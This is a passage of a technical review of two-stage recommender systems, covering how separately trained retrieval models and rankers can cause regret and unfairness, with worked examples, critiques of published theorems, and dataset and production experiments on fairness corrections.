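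These failures depend on the set-up. With all the features, Q would predict every reward correctly. If it could propose two items instead of one, the ranker would receive the best item in both examples, and real retrieval stages pass on hundreds. Hron and colleagues describe their pools as essentially adversarial. The examples can easily be extended to more items, and the researchers expect similar results for non-linear models but haven't proved them. In their experiments, pipelines did much better than any of their retrieval models alone, because the ranker corrected many of the retrieval models' mistakes. Proposition 2 rules out a general guarantee for separately trained retrieval models, but gives no estimate of how often they fail.

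### Learning only from what the ranker shows

In a running system, people respond only to the items they see, so a retrieval model gains no data about a job it proposes if the ranker never shows it. Hron and colleagues point out that this creates a feedback loop. The ranker's choices determine which data the retrieval models learn from, the data determine what they propose, and the proposals determine what the ranker can choose. If a ranker that weights clicks heavily shows job A whenever both A and B are proposed, the retrieval model collects thousands of responses to A and none to B.

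The loop also affects testing. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that testing a new retrieval model on data from earlier models can carry those models' blind spots forward. A new model that finds B gets no credit for it, because the log contains no response to B.

Exploration, which means occasionally trying uncertain items, is the usual way to fill such gaps. LinUCB does this nearly as well as any method can in a single-stage system. But Hron et al. showed in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (2020) that its regret can grow linearly when a platform uses it in both stages.

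An invented example with three items shows how this could happen. P always proposes item 1, worth 1/2. Q chooses between item 2, worth 1/4, and item 3, worth 3/4, and at first happens to score item 2 higher. The ranker's richer features imply that item 2 is worth half as much as item 1, so showing item 1 repeatedly is enough for the ranker to learn that item 2 is worse, and it never shows item 2. Q receives no feedback on either of its items, so it keeps scoring item 2 higher and proposing it. Item 3 never reaches the ranker, and every time the system shows an item worth 1/4 less than the best one. Q's uncertainty bonus can't correct the mistake, because it affects only what Q proposes and not what people see.

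According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2020 paper proposes fixing this by sharing statistics between the ranker and the retrieval models, which requires very little extra computation. In the example, Q could then use the ranker's evidence that item 2 is poor and move on to item 3.

### What linear regret means

Regret is linear if the average loss per recommendation doesn't shrink to zero, however long the system runs. If a system's total regret is the square root of the number of recommendations, it loses 100 over ten thousand recommendations and 1,000 over a million, so its average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A system that loses 0.01 on every recommendation also loses 100 over ten thousand, but it loses 10,000 over a million because its average loss stays at 0.01.

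Linear regret doesn't indicate how large the loss is. A system that always earns 99% of the best possible reward has linear regret, and so does one that chooses at random. Hron and colleagues warn in their abstract that training retrieval models independently can lead to "performance on par with uniformly random recommendations". They prove a weaker claim in Proposition 2, that the average loss can stay above zero. In the three-item example, the badly trained system earns 1/2, while showing one of the three items at random would earn 7/12 on average. In the four-item example, it earns 3/4, slightly more than the roughly 0.70 that random choice would earn.

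Replacing the badly trained Q with a random choice would improve the system in both examples. If Q proposed a random item from its pool and the ranker still chose the better candidate, the system would earn 3/4 in the three-item example and 7/8 in the four-item one.

Most real recommenders probably have linear regret, because every retrieval model is a simplification and, as Hron and colleagues note, a model too simple for its data typically loses a constant amount per recommendation. A platform should therefore care more about the size of that loss than about whether its regret is linear.

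### Training retrieval with the ranker in mind

One reply is to train the retrieval model on what the whole system will do with its candidates. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Learning in Two-stage Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this with logged data. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) gives the formula. The probability that the system shows item a to a person in situation s is

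π(a | s) = Σ p(C | s) q(a | C, s)

where the sum runs over all possible candidate lists C, p is the probability that retrieval produces the list, and q is the probability that the ranker then shows a. The method multiplies each reward in the log by the new system's probability of showing that item, divided by the old system's probability. It then adjusts the retrieval model to raise the weighted total, and leaves the ranker as it is.

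Suppose the old system showed job B to 10% of developers like the one in the example. A new retrieval model would put B on half of its lists, and the ranker would show it from 80% of those. The new system would then show B 40% of the time, so each logged reward from B gets a weight of four. If the ranker would never show B, the weight is zero, and proposing B adds nothing to the retrieval model's reward. The training therefore discourages the model from filling its list with items that the ranker will reject. This training can also compensate for a faulty ranker, if the logged rewards reflect what the developer values. With the click-heavy ranker, leaving A off the list would increase the retrieval model's reward. But the model would then be adapted to that ranker's faults, and the retrieval team might have to retrain it whenever the ranking team changed the ranker's weights.

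Hron and colleagues object that importance weighting lets engineers adjust a retrieval model's training but doesn't identify the best adjustment. The sum over lists is also difficult in practice, because a site that picks 10 candidates from 1,000 items has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible lists, and each visit provides evidence about only one of them.

*Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* (Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise in the exact training signal grows exponentially with the length of the list. The paper attributes this to how the method assigns credit. If a person likes one item from a list of ten, the exact method makes the whole list more likely, including items the person never saw. The paper's alternative raises only the probability that the liked item appears on some list.

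The alternative is slightly biased because it ignores which other items were on the list. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that it still learns to separate the best items from the rest if the ranker is reasonable. Roughly, this means the ranker may favour a worse item over a better one, but only by a smaller factor than the ratio of their true values. Since B is worth about 1.8 times as much as A, a ranker could show A up to about 1.8 times as readily as B and still meet this condition. A ranker that picks at random also meets it, but one that shows A whenever it has the choice could fail.

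In a simulation with 1,000 users, 1,000 items and lists of 20, the alternative reached 95% of the exact method's final performance about three times as fast, although the exact method's final performance was very slightly better. Both methods used simplifications that keep the computation stable. When Kiyohara and colleagues used a ranker that put the items in reverse order, every training method produced a poor system, with scores of about 1 instead of more than 8.

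Importance weighting also can't value items that the old retrieval stage never proposed. Wang and colleagues show that it in effect counts the reward from these items as zero. If half of a new system's recommendations are jobs that the old one never retrieved, and those jobs are as good as the others, the new system will look about half as good as it is. Wang and colleagues estimate the missing rewards using predictions and logged rewards from similar old items, which works to the extent that the predictions are accurate or the items are alike.

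Chapagain is more cautious and penalises systems that rely on items the log rarely covers. The penalty does little harm if the best system is already well covered, but it can exclude the best system if that system depends on rarely shown items. The only way to find out whether those items are any good is to show some of them to people.

### Learning which model should cover which items

Hron and colleagues first address this problem through the choice of item pools. Engineers usually decide which items each retrieval model covers, so they can avoid the assignments that cause the problem. In the four-item example, suppose one model covers items 2 and 3, the other covers items 1 and 4, and each trains on its own pool. The model with items 2 and 3 predicts both rewards exactly, because neither of the conflicting items is in its pool. It proposes item 2, and the system earns the full reward of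 1 with the same two features as before.

Dividing millions of items well by hand would be hard, so Hron and colleagues propose learning the division with a mixture of experts. This is a set of models plus a gate that sets how much weight each model gets for each user and item. Training adjusts the models and the gate together to predict the observed rewards as well as possible. A model's errors on an item barely affect training when its weight on that item is close to zero, so it can specialise in the items it predicts well. The calculation sums over the models, perhaps ten or twenty, instead of over every possible list. Engineers can keep the gate in the live system, or use it once to divide the items and then discard it.

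In tests on Amazon product data, learned divisions mostly beat random ones, though training can settle on a poor division or overfit a small dataset. The method makes better use of simple retrieval models, but it doesn't account for the ranker, so it would not stop a click-heavy ranker from showing job A.

Kiyohara and colleagues combined specialised retrieval models with training that takes account of the ranker. In a simulation that showed one item at a time, five specialised models scored 8.88, against 8.44 for a single model with the same training. When the simulation showed five items, a single model with the simplified exact method scored best.

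## Theory: why fair models can make an unfair system

A system can also be unfair even when each of its models is fair on its own. Theorists first showed this for yes-or-no decisions and later for the scores that a ranker combines.

### Advertisers that are fair until they compete

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mainly uses a standard called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances of a good outcome. To apply it, someone has to assign each pair of people a distance from 0 to 1 that measures how different they are for that task. A decision rule is fair if the difference between two people's chances never exceeds the distance between them.

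The running example is a web page with one advertising slot and two advertisers, one offering a job and the other household goods. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so the distance between them is 0, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. Their interest in household goods differs by 0.6, and the goods advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Beth with probability 0.2. Both advertisers meet the standard. But if the goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job ad with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and Beth with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

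Letting the job advertiser win instead doesn't solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove in Theorem 1 that, for any two tasks with non-trivial distances and any rule for choosing between competing bids, there are fair advertisers whose competition produces an unfair result. Some pairs of fair advertisers still produce a fair one. For example, if the goods advertiser bid for everyone with the same probability, Ana and Beth would still have equal chances of seeing the job ad.

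One remedy is for the platform to pick an advertiser at random before anyone bids, and then run only that advertiser's rule. With a fair coin, each woman sees the job ad 25% of the time. The platform can do this without the advertisers' cooperation, but the slot stays empty more often. Ana sees an ad of some kind 65% of the time instead of 90%, and Beth 35% instead of 60%.

Repeated chances can also widen a small difference. Suppose two students' qualifications differ by 0.1, and every college admits one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1. If both apply to five colleges, their chances of getting at least one offer are about 67% and 41%. With many more applications, the difference shrinks again because both students are almost certain to get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that adding a fair college to a fair set keeps the set fair if the existing colleges together,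 and the new college alone, give everyone at least an even chance of admission.

Group standards, which compare averages across groups, can falsely indicate unfairness when decisions are combined. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. After two applications, 93.75% of group B has at least one acceptance, compared with 87.5% of group A. The results no longer meet the group standard, although no two people's chances are further apart than before.

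Group standards can also miss harm to a subgroup. Suppose a job ad reaches 60% of men, but household goods advertisers outbid it for every new mother, and new mothers are 20% of women. The job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women and raises its bids until it reaches 75% of other women. The ad now reaches 60% of women overall and meets the group standard, but no new mothers see it. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the job advertiser may have no data on who is a parent, and that collecting it may be illegal.

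### Two fair rankings of four books

Recommenders usually combine scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four books. One model predicts the probability that a reader clicks on a book, and another predicts the rating the reader would give it after clicking. The site ranks the books by the product of the two predictions.

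| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted click probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The fairness goal here is for both groups of authors to get equal exposure, or the same attention from their positions in the list. Either model alone ranks the non-white authors first and fourth and the white authors second and third. If the top two positions count as high exposure and the bottom two as low, each group has one of each. Ranking by the product puts the white authors in both of the top positions.

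This happens because two numbers with the same sum have a larger product when they are closer together. Each book's two scores add up to 0.5, but 0.2 × 0.3 is larger than 0.1 × 0.4. Smaller gaps between the scores can produce the same result, since a ranking depends only on their order. The result also doesn't depend on treating the top two positions as equal. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use a steeper formula that gives position r an exposure of r to the power −0.65. Under that formula, the non-white authors get about 56% of the exposure from either model alone and about 35% from the product.

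A ranker that adds scores, like LinkedIn's, can fail in the same way. If every 0.3 in the table were 0.35, neither model's ranking would change, but the white authors' scores would add up to 0.55 and the non-white authors' to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also consider pairwise accuracy, which measures how often the system ranks a clicked item above an unclicked item from the other group. In their example, each model is right half the time, whichever group the clicked item comes from. After multiplication, the system is still right half the time when the clicked item comes from group B, but never when it comes from group A. Both models are no better than guessing, so the example shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is among useful models.

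Improving one model can also make the system less fair. If the click model favours one group and the rating model favours the other by the same amount, the two biases may cancel out. If a team then removes the click model's bias, that model's fairness metric improves, but nothing offsets the rating model's bias any more.

### When fair scores stay fair together

Wang and colleagues also prove that fairness carries over from the models to the system under certain conditions. They take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and count a model as fair if its median log score is the same for both groups. If each group's log scores and their totals are distributed symmetrically, then both groups also have the same median total. The proof relies on the median of a symmetric distribution being equal to its mean, because means always add up across models and medians generally don't. The four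 books don't contradict this theorem, because the groups' medians are equal in the original scores but not in the logarithms.

The condition on the totals matters because the totals can be skewed even when each model's scores are symmetric. Suppose each group has three books, and both models give each group log scores of −1, 0 and 1. In the first group, the books score (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), so their totals are −1, −1 and 2. In the second group, they score (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), so all three totals are 0. Each model gives the two groups the same median score, but the median totals are −1 and 0, and the second group takes two of the top three places. An auditor who examined the models separately would find no difference between the groups, because the groups differ only in how the two models' scores are paired.

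Correlation can also make the system unfair when the totals are symmetric. Suppose two groups of books are the same size, and each group's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both models. In group A the two scores are independent. In group B they have a correlation of −0.7, so books that score high in one model tend to score low in the other. Half of each group has a total above 0, as the theorem implies. But the totals have a standard deviation of about 1.4 in group A and only about 0.8 in group B. About 8% of group A has a total above 2, compared with 0.5% of group B, so group A makes up about 94% of the books above that total.

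Wang and colleagues simulated such a case and found that a considerable gap remained after they corrected both models. They attribute the gap to a loss of symmetry, but totals like these stay normally distributed and therefore symmetric. The more likely cause is the difference in spread, combined with a measure of exposure that gives extra weight to the top ranks. Equal medians guarantee equal shares of the top half of the list, but not of the ten items that a site might show out of thousands.

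The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and real scores may come close enough to meeting them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which included a large production recommender, correcting each component separately removed most of the unfairness.

### Filters in sequence

Unfairness can also build up from one stage of a cascade to the next. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) studies hiring in two steps, an interview and then a job offer. It starts from equal opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of success regardless of their group.

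Under certain conditions, unequal chances multiply across stages. If qualified minority applicants are 90% as likely as qualified majority applicants to get an interview, and 90% as likely to get an offer once interviewed, they are 81% as likely to get the job. Corrections multiply too. In one of Bower and colleagues' examples, a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants interviews 20 people and hires two. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview and then treats everyone equally, it hires 0.5 minority applicants on average. The result is the same if it treats everyone equally at the interview stage and makes minority interviewees three times as likely to get an offer.

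This arithmetic works only if the company judges the fairness of the interview stage among people who are qualified for the job. Suppose the company interviews everyone with a good CV. Among qualified people, 90% of the majority have a good CV but only 60% of the minority do, perhaps because fewer of them had help writing one. Both the interview and hiring stages treat people with good CVs equally, but qualified minority applicants are still only two thirds as likely to get the job. Similarly, a retrieval stage could be equally good for men and women at finding jobs they will click on, but much worse for women at finding jobs they would be hired for.

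A later stage can't always correct unfairness from an earlier one. As Bower and colleagues note, if a company interviews only one or two minority applicants, it can hire at most that many of them.

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two fair stages can combine to produce the maximum possible unfairness. Suppose a company divides its staff into teams and picks one team at random for a project, so everyone has the same chance of selection. It then promotes everyone on the project if they belong to one particular team, and nobody otherwise. This stage is also fair, because it treats everyone on the chosen team the same. Yet two equally able people can have completely different prospects of promotion if only one of them belongs to the favoured team.

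Less contrived cases arise when people compete with whoever else was selected at an earlier stage. If a company promotes the best performer on each project and always pairs minority staff with a more experienced majority colleague, the minority staff will rarely win promotion. The company might pair them this way to give everyone a mentor. In a recommender, suppose two equally good jobs each reach the ranker half the time, the first always alongside a better job and the second always alongside worse ones. If the site shows only the top-ranked job, people see the second job half the time and never see the first.

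Auditing each stage separately would miss all of this. Testing the whole pipeline would catch it, but Dwork and colleagues object that the designers of any one stage can't learn from such a test what to change, and that it ties every stage to the current design of the others. They propose designing the first stage so that similar people have similar chances of being placed in similar groups. Later teams can then change their rules within agreed limits, and the first team needs to know only those limits. Hron and colleagues found that a ranker can be trained without regard to retrieval, but fairness requires some coordination between the stages.

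### Fairness in what reaches the ranker

*Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) applies item-side fairness to the retrieval stage. Its example is a shopping site that wants to treat small and large businesses equitably. If the site's retrieval model underrates small businesses, the candidate list may contain too few of their relevant products for any ranker to produce a fair page. Fair ranking methods may not help, because they typically give each group exposure in proportion to its share of the candidates, and that share is already too small.

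Their solution is to set a target number of relevant items for each group and take as many of the group's top-scored items as are needed to reach that target on average. Suppose the site wants five relevant products from each group. If a quarter of the top-scored products from large businesses are relevant, the site needs 20 of them. If the model is worse at judging products from small businesses, and only a tenth of their top-scored products are relevant, the site needs 50.

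The site has to estimate these numbers from past behaviour, such as clicks, and it might get them wrong. Wang and Joachims therefore use a lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of how many relevant items each list length would yield. Testing many lengths raises the chance that at least one bound is too optimistic, so one of their rules makes each test stricter. With 100 possible lengths and an overall failure rate of 5%, each bound may fail only 0.05% of the time.

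The other rule keeps the failure rate of each test at 5%, but accepts a length only if every longer one under consideration also passes. Because a longer list never contains fewer relevant items, the rule can pick a list that is too short only if the bound is too optimistic at the length just below the shortest adequate one. That happens at most 5% of the time.

Both rules work even if the retrieval model is biased, as long as the longest list considered would be adequate. A worse model leads to a longer list instead of an unfair one, so the platform needs more computing time. Wang and Joachims see this as an incentive to improve the model and to collect more data on the groups for which its predictions are poor. But Zhang and colleagues found that a longer list can also make the ranker less accurate. The target is an average over all requests, so some individual lists will fall short. The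 guarantee also covers only what reaches the ranker, which may still put every small business at the bottom.

### When groups want different things

The people who receive recommendations can also fare unequally, even if every prediction about them is correct. Hsu and colleagues trace this to differences in what people value. They define the utility of a job to a member of group g as

u_g(x, j) = β_{g,1} p₁(x, j) + … + β_{g,K} p_K(x, j)

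where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the outcomes, such as a click or an application, and the βs are the group's true weights, meaning how much each outcome is worth to its members. The group's utility is the average of u_g over the jobs that the system actually shows to its members. The formula looks like the platform's ranking score, but the serving weights α are the same for everyone, while the true weights can differ between groups.

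A lemma connects the platform's predictions to this definition when its models are calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, people apply to 30% of the jobs that a calibrated model gives a 30% chance of an application. The platform can then, in effect, calculate utility from predictions instead of outcomes. If it also set its serving weights equal to one group's true weights, it would show that group the best retrieved jobs that its predictions could identify.

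The model has to be calibrated within each group, not just overall. Suppose a model predicts a 30% application rate for a set of jobs, and the true rates are 35% for the majority, who are 80% of users, and 10% for the minority. The overall rate is exactly 30%, so the model looks calibrated, but it greatly overestimates how useful those jobs are to the minority. A calibrated model can also be uninformative. For example, one that predicts the average click rate for every job is calibrated but doesn't help users choose between jobs.

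Hsu and colleagues then split the difference between two groups' utilities into three terms. They use a shared distribution of features, which covers the kinds of people who appear in both groups. Suppose experienced workers get a utility of 0.8 in the majority and 0.7 in the minority, and inexperienced workers get 0.6 and 0.5. Three quarters of the majority are experienced, against one quarter of the minority, so the groups average 0.75 and 0.55. If the shared population is half experienced, the gap of 0.20 splits as follows:

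- 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, because the majority has more experienced workers than the shared population
- 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, because people with the same experience get different utility in the two groups
- 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, because the minority has fewer experienced workers than the shared population

Only the middle term compares people with the same features. It includes differences in what people want, but also in what happens to them, for example if employers reply less often to equally experienced minority applicants.

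### The two jobs again

The serving weights used earlier for jobs A and B, 0.68 for clicks and 0.32 for applications, could be the average of two groups' true weights. Suppose 80% of users have true weights of 0.8 for clicks and 0.2 for applications, and the other 20% have 0.2 and 0.8. The average click weight is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Everyone has the same features and the same probabilities of clicking and applying, and both scoring models predict these probabilities perfectly.

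With the averaged weights, the system shows job A to everyone. Job A's utility is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the majority and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 for the minority, a gap of 0.42. An auditor comparing the two models' accuracy across groups would find no difference. Since everyone has the same features, the whole gap falls in the middle term of the split.

The table compares this rule with some alternatives. The gap is the majority's utility minus the minority's.

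| What the platform shows | Majority | Minority | Gap | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A to everyone (averaged weights) | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Job B to everyone (click weight below about 0.45) | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.24 | 0.43 |
| Job B to a random 64% of each group, job A to the rest | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Each group's preferred job (weights by group) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

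The averaged weights are the best choice if the platform wants the highest average utility from a single set of weights, because a job's score under them equals its utility to the average user. The minority loses partly because its smaller size gives its preferences less influence on the average. But even if the groups were equally large, the averaged click weight would be 0.5 and the platform would still show A. It would switch to B only once the second group made up about 58% of users.

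Perfect equality is possible, but it gives everyone a utility of 0.52, which is much worse for the majority and worse for the average user. Using separate weights for each group raises the minority's utility from 0.34 to 0.62 without lowering the majority's. A gap of 0.14 remains because even the minority's preferred job is worth less to it than job A is to the majority. This comparison assumes that a utility of 0.62 means the same thing in both groups, which nobody can check from clicks and applications.

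### What the theorems prove

The 2024 version of Hsu and colleagues' paper contains two theorems that link parts of the system to the utility gap. Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound on the gap, and the last two terms of the bound depend on how far the serving weights are from each group's true weights. The bound limits how large the gap can be, but it doesn't imply that one set of weights must leave a gap whenever two groups want different things. For example, if the only available job had click and application probabilities of 0.5 each, both groups would get a utility of 0.5, however different their true weights.

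The bound also does not help a platform choose between the two groups' weights. If the serving weights lie between the groups' true weights, moving them towards one group moves them away from the other by the same amount. The bound's last two terms therefore have the same total anywhere in that range, unless the change affects which job the system shows. In the two-job case, multiplying each distance by the probability of its outcome gives a total of 0.66 for any click weight between about 0.45 and 0.8, while the actual gap is 0.42. Once the platform shows B, the total is 0.60 and the actual gap is 0.24 in the minority's favour.

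In Theorem 3.3, Hsu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a gap in retrieval quality forces a gap in utility, but this doesn't follow as stated. They measure the quality of a candidate list by adding up each job's outcomes with equal weight and taking the highest total, but users may not value the outcomes equally. Suppose everyone's true weights for three outcomes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A job that produces only the first two outcomes has a quality of 2 and a utility of 0.2, while a job that produces only the third has a quality of 1 and a utility of 0.8. If retrieval finds the first job for one group and the second for another, the group with the better retrieval score is much worse off. With true weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, both jobs would have a utility of 0.5, so the same retrieval gap would produce no utility gap.

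The measure also takes the highest total after the outcomes have happened, so it credits retrieval for luck that no ranker could predict. Suppose the only outcome is an application. One group's list has ten jobs, each with an independent 10% chance of an application, and the other group's list has a single job with a 30% chance. At least one of the ten jobs would get an application about 65% of the time, so the first list scores about 0.65 and the second scores 0.30. But the ranker has to pick a job before the outcomes happen, so the first group's utility is 0.10 and the second group's is 0.30.

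The proof has another gap, because it derives upper limits on the utility each group can get from its candidates and then treats the groups as if they reached those limits. A group with a higher limit can still end up with the same utility as the other group, or less, if the ranker serves it badly.

Two changes would repair the theorem. The first is to measure retrieval by the expected utility of the best job on the list, using the group's own true weights. Each group's utility is then its retrieval quality minus its ranker regret, as in the previous section, so

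utility gap = retrieval gap − (regret of the better-served group − regret of the other group)

The second change is to assume that the ranker shows the better-served group its best retrieved job. That group's regret is then zero. The other group's regret can't be negative, so the utility gap is at least as large as the retrieval gap.

The two-job case shows why the assumption matters. Both groups receive the same two candidates, but the majority's best candidate is worth 0.76 to it and the minority's is worth 0.62, so by this measure the retrieval gap is 0.14. When the platform shows A, the majority has no regret and the minority has a regret of 0.28, so the utility gap is 0.42. When the platform shows B, the majority has a regret of 0.38 and the minority has none, so the minority is ahead by 0.24 even though retrieval still favours the majority.

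In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Hsu and colleagues promise formal insights into the limitations of focusing only on model-level fairness. The two-job case establishes the basic limitation, but neither theorem shows how large the utility gaps usually are.

### One set of weights, or one for each group

The main objection to using different weights for each group, which the table seems to favor, is legal. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, from disparate impact, which means applying the same rule to everyone with unequal results. A platform that ranked jobs with one set of weights for women and another for men would risk disparate treatment, even if it meant to help both. Hsu and colleagues give this as their reason for using one set of weights for everyone.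 They search for the set that best balances total utility against equality between groups.

A single set of weights can't achieve much in the two-job case because it shows everyone the same job, either A or B. It can do more when users and jobs vary. For example, if the minority's features made the models predict fewer clicks on jobs like A, the same weights could show the two groups different jobs. A small change in the weights would then affect only the people for whom two jobs had nearly equal scores.

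Group weights also face practical objections. Wang and colleagues prefer to correct models during training because, they note, platforms often don't know users' demographics when they serve recommendations. The platform would also have to estimate what each outcome is worth to each group, and behaviour alone may not reveal it. In the two-job case, both groups click and apply at exactly the same rates, so the platform would have to learn their true weights another way, such as by asking them.

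People within a group also differ. Suppose 30% of the minority share the majority's true weights. The minority's average click weight is then 0.38, so a platform using group weights would still show job B to all of them. Most would gain, but the 30% would have their utility cut from 0.76 to 0.38 because of their group. Individual weights would avoid this, and the platform wouldn't need to know anyone's group. But it would need reliable evidence about what each person values, and inferring this from clicks would bring back the problems with proxies.

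The same choice comes up on the item side. Wang and Joachims' method sets a separate threshold for each group. This seems harmless when the groups are small and large businesses, but in a recruiter's search for candidates, separate thresholds for men and women would treat people differently by sex. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may accept a preference at the interview stage more readily than one at the hiring stage. A correction might therefore be easier to defend at retrieval, but the law could still treat it as a difference in treatment.

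## Tests on datasets and in simulation

The theorems show that good parts can make a bad system, but not how often this happens. Experiments on stored or simulated data can begin to answer that, because the experimenters know or decide how good each item is, including items that a live platform would never have shown. But they must make assumptions about how people would have responded.

### Where pipelines lose good items

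In 2021, Hron and colleagues tested two-stage pipelines on a synthetic dataset and on one built from Amazon product reviews. In the Amazon task, the system picks a category for a product and earns a reward of 1 if the product belongs to that category, and 0 otherwise. About 11% of the possible choices earn a reward of 1.

The experiments imitated the simple, fast models that platforms use for retrieval by giving each retrieval model only a random subset of the features. Each retrieval model proposed one item, and the ranker had every feature (400 in the Amazon data). The experiments were run with 30 random seeds, which left little doubt about the averages.

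When a pipeline had few retrieval models, most of its regret was retrieval regret, because the best item often never reached the ranker. As the number of retrieval models grew, total regret fell and ranker regret made up most of what remained. Improving only the ranker would therefore have helped little in pipelines with few retrieval models, and much more in pipelines with many.

Part of this pattern comes from the data. Hron and colleagues point out that if a tenth of the items are equally good, ten retrieval models that each pick one item at random will propose at least one good item about 65% of the time. If only one item in a hundred were good, that would fall to less than 10%. A job site has few suitable vacancies for each person, so its retrieval models probably need to propose far more vacancies before the ranker becomes the main problem.

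With ten or twenty retrieval models and 100 items, the learned divisions of the catalogue described earlier usually beat random ones on precision and recall in the top five. The exceptions came mainly with only 100 training examples per item, or with models large enough to overfit. But engineers rarely divide a catalogue at random. They might divide it by country or product type, and the experiment doesn't show how much a learned division would improve on those. Hron and colleagues also call their lack of access to a production system a major limitation.

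Most public datasets make such tests difficult because they record only the items that users saw. *RecFlow* (2024), a dataset from an industrial recommender, also includes a sample of the items that each stage discarded.

*UniRec* (2026) uses this dataset to compare ways of training a ranker and the middle stage that supplies it with items. One measure is Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that the two stages put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Training both stages without explicitly aligning them gave a tau of 0.48, meaning that they put about 74% of pairs in the same order. A rival method that trained only the middle stage to follow the ranker's order had a slightly higher tau of 0.52. Training both stages and aligning them raised tau to 0.60, or about 80% of pairs in the same order.

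Two stages can also agree on the wrong items, so agreement alone is weak evidence of better recommendations. The aligned system ranked items better, with an AUC within groups of items of 0.633, against 0.616 for the best alternative. The gain is modest, and alignment may not account for all of it because the method changed other things too. Some of the other quality measures cover only items that the original platform had shown, so they can't show whether the new system would have kept good items that the old one discarded.

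### Correcting each model separately

Wang and colleagues developed counterfactual testing, a way to estimate whether making individual models fair would make the whole system fair, before retraining any of them. They take the scores that each model has already produced, alter one model's scores to simulate a fair version of it, recombine them with the other models' scores and measure the fairness of the new ranking. They repeat this for each model, and for all of them together.

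They alter the scores mainly by distribution matching. Suppose a click model scores three books by one group of authors at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three by another group at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Matching changes the second group's scores to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order within each group stays the same, but neither group scores higher overall. Normalisation is a simpler alternative that subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

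The first test of both methods used synthetic data with 1,000 items in each group. Group A's scores averaged 10 in one model and 5 in the other, while group B's averaged 9 and 4. The system multiplied each item's two scores. The table shows the exposure gap, which is group A's exposure minus group B's, divided by the total. In the last column, group B items that score high in one model tend to score low in the other.

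| Correction | Gap with independent scores | Gap with anti-correlated scores in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Match model 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Match model 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Match both | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Normalise model 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Normalise model 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Normalise both | −0.03 | 0.39 |

With independent scores, matching both models removes essentially the whole gap. Matching model 2 helps more than matching model 1 because the system multiplies scores, and 5 is 25% more than 4 while 10 is only 11% more than 9. With anti-correlated scores, matching both still leaves almost half the gap, probably because of the difference in spread described earlier.

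On the anti-correlated data, normalising both models does worse than normalising either one alone, probably because of a flaw in the method. A normalised score is negative if an item is below its group's average, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. An item that does badly in both models can therefore outrank an average item. About half of group A ends up with a positive product, compared with a quarter of group B. Normalising a single model makes its scores vary so much, relative to their size, that the ranking depends mostly on that model.

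Wang and colleagues also tested matching on a public dataset of German credit applicants, using a made-up score that combined four attributes, including age and the amount borrowed. Correcting all four attributes reduced the exposure gap between men and women from 0.22 to 0.07, while correcting one reduced it only to between 0.17 and 0.20.

Their most important test used a large production recommender with three models, one predicting clicks and two predicting different signs of satisfaction. They measured pairwise accuracy instead of exposure. Before any correction, pairwise accuracy was 0.59 when the clicked item came from group A and 0.74 when it came from group B, a gap of 0.155. They simulated corrections first, then retrained the real models with a penalty for treating the groups differently.

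| Models corrected | Accuracy gap, simulated | Accuracy gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.024 | 0.013 |

This is the strongest evidence that separate fixes can be enough. Each model's penalty depended only on its own scores, so three teams could have made these changes without coordinating. Together, the changes removed about 90% of the original gap in a real system with real users' clicks. The theorems show that this cannot be guaranteed to work elsewhere, but an engineer with a similar system would have good reason to try it first.

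The simulation correctly predicted that the team would have to correct all three models, but it was less useful for deciding which to correct first. It ranked the first satisfaction model as the most valuable to fix and the second as the least, while retraining produced the opposite order. The retrained models ran on slightly different data, which may explain some of the difference.

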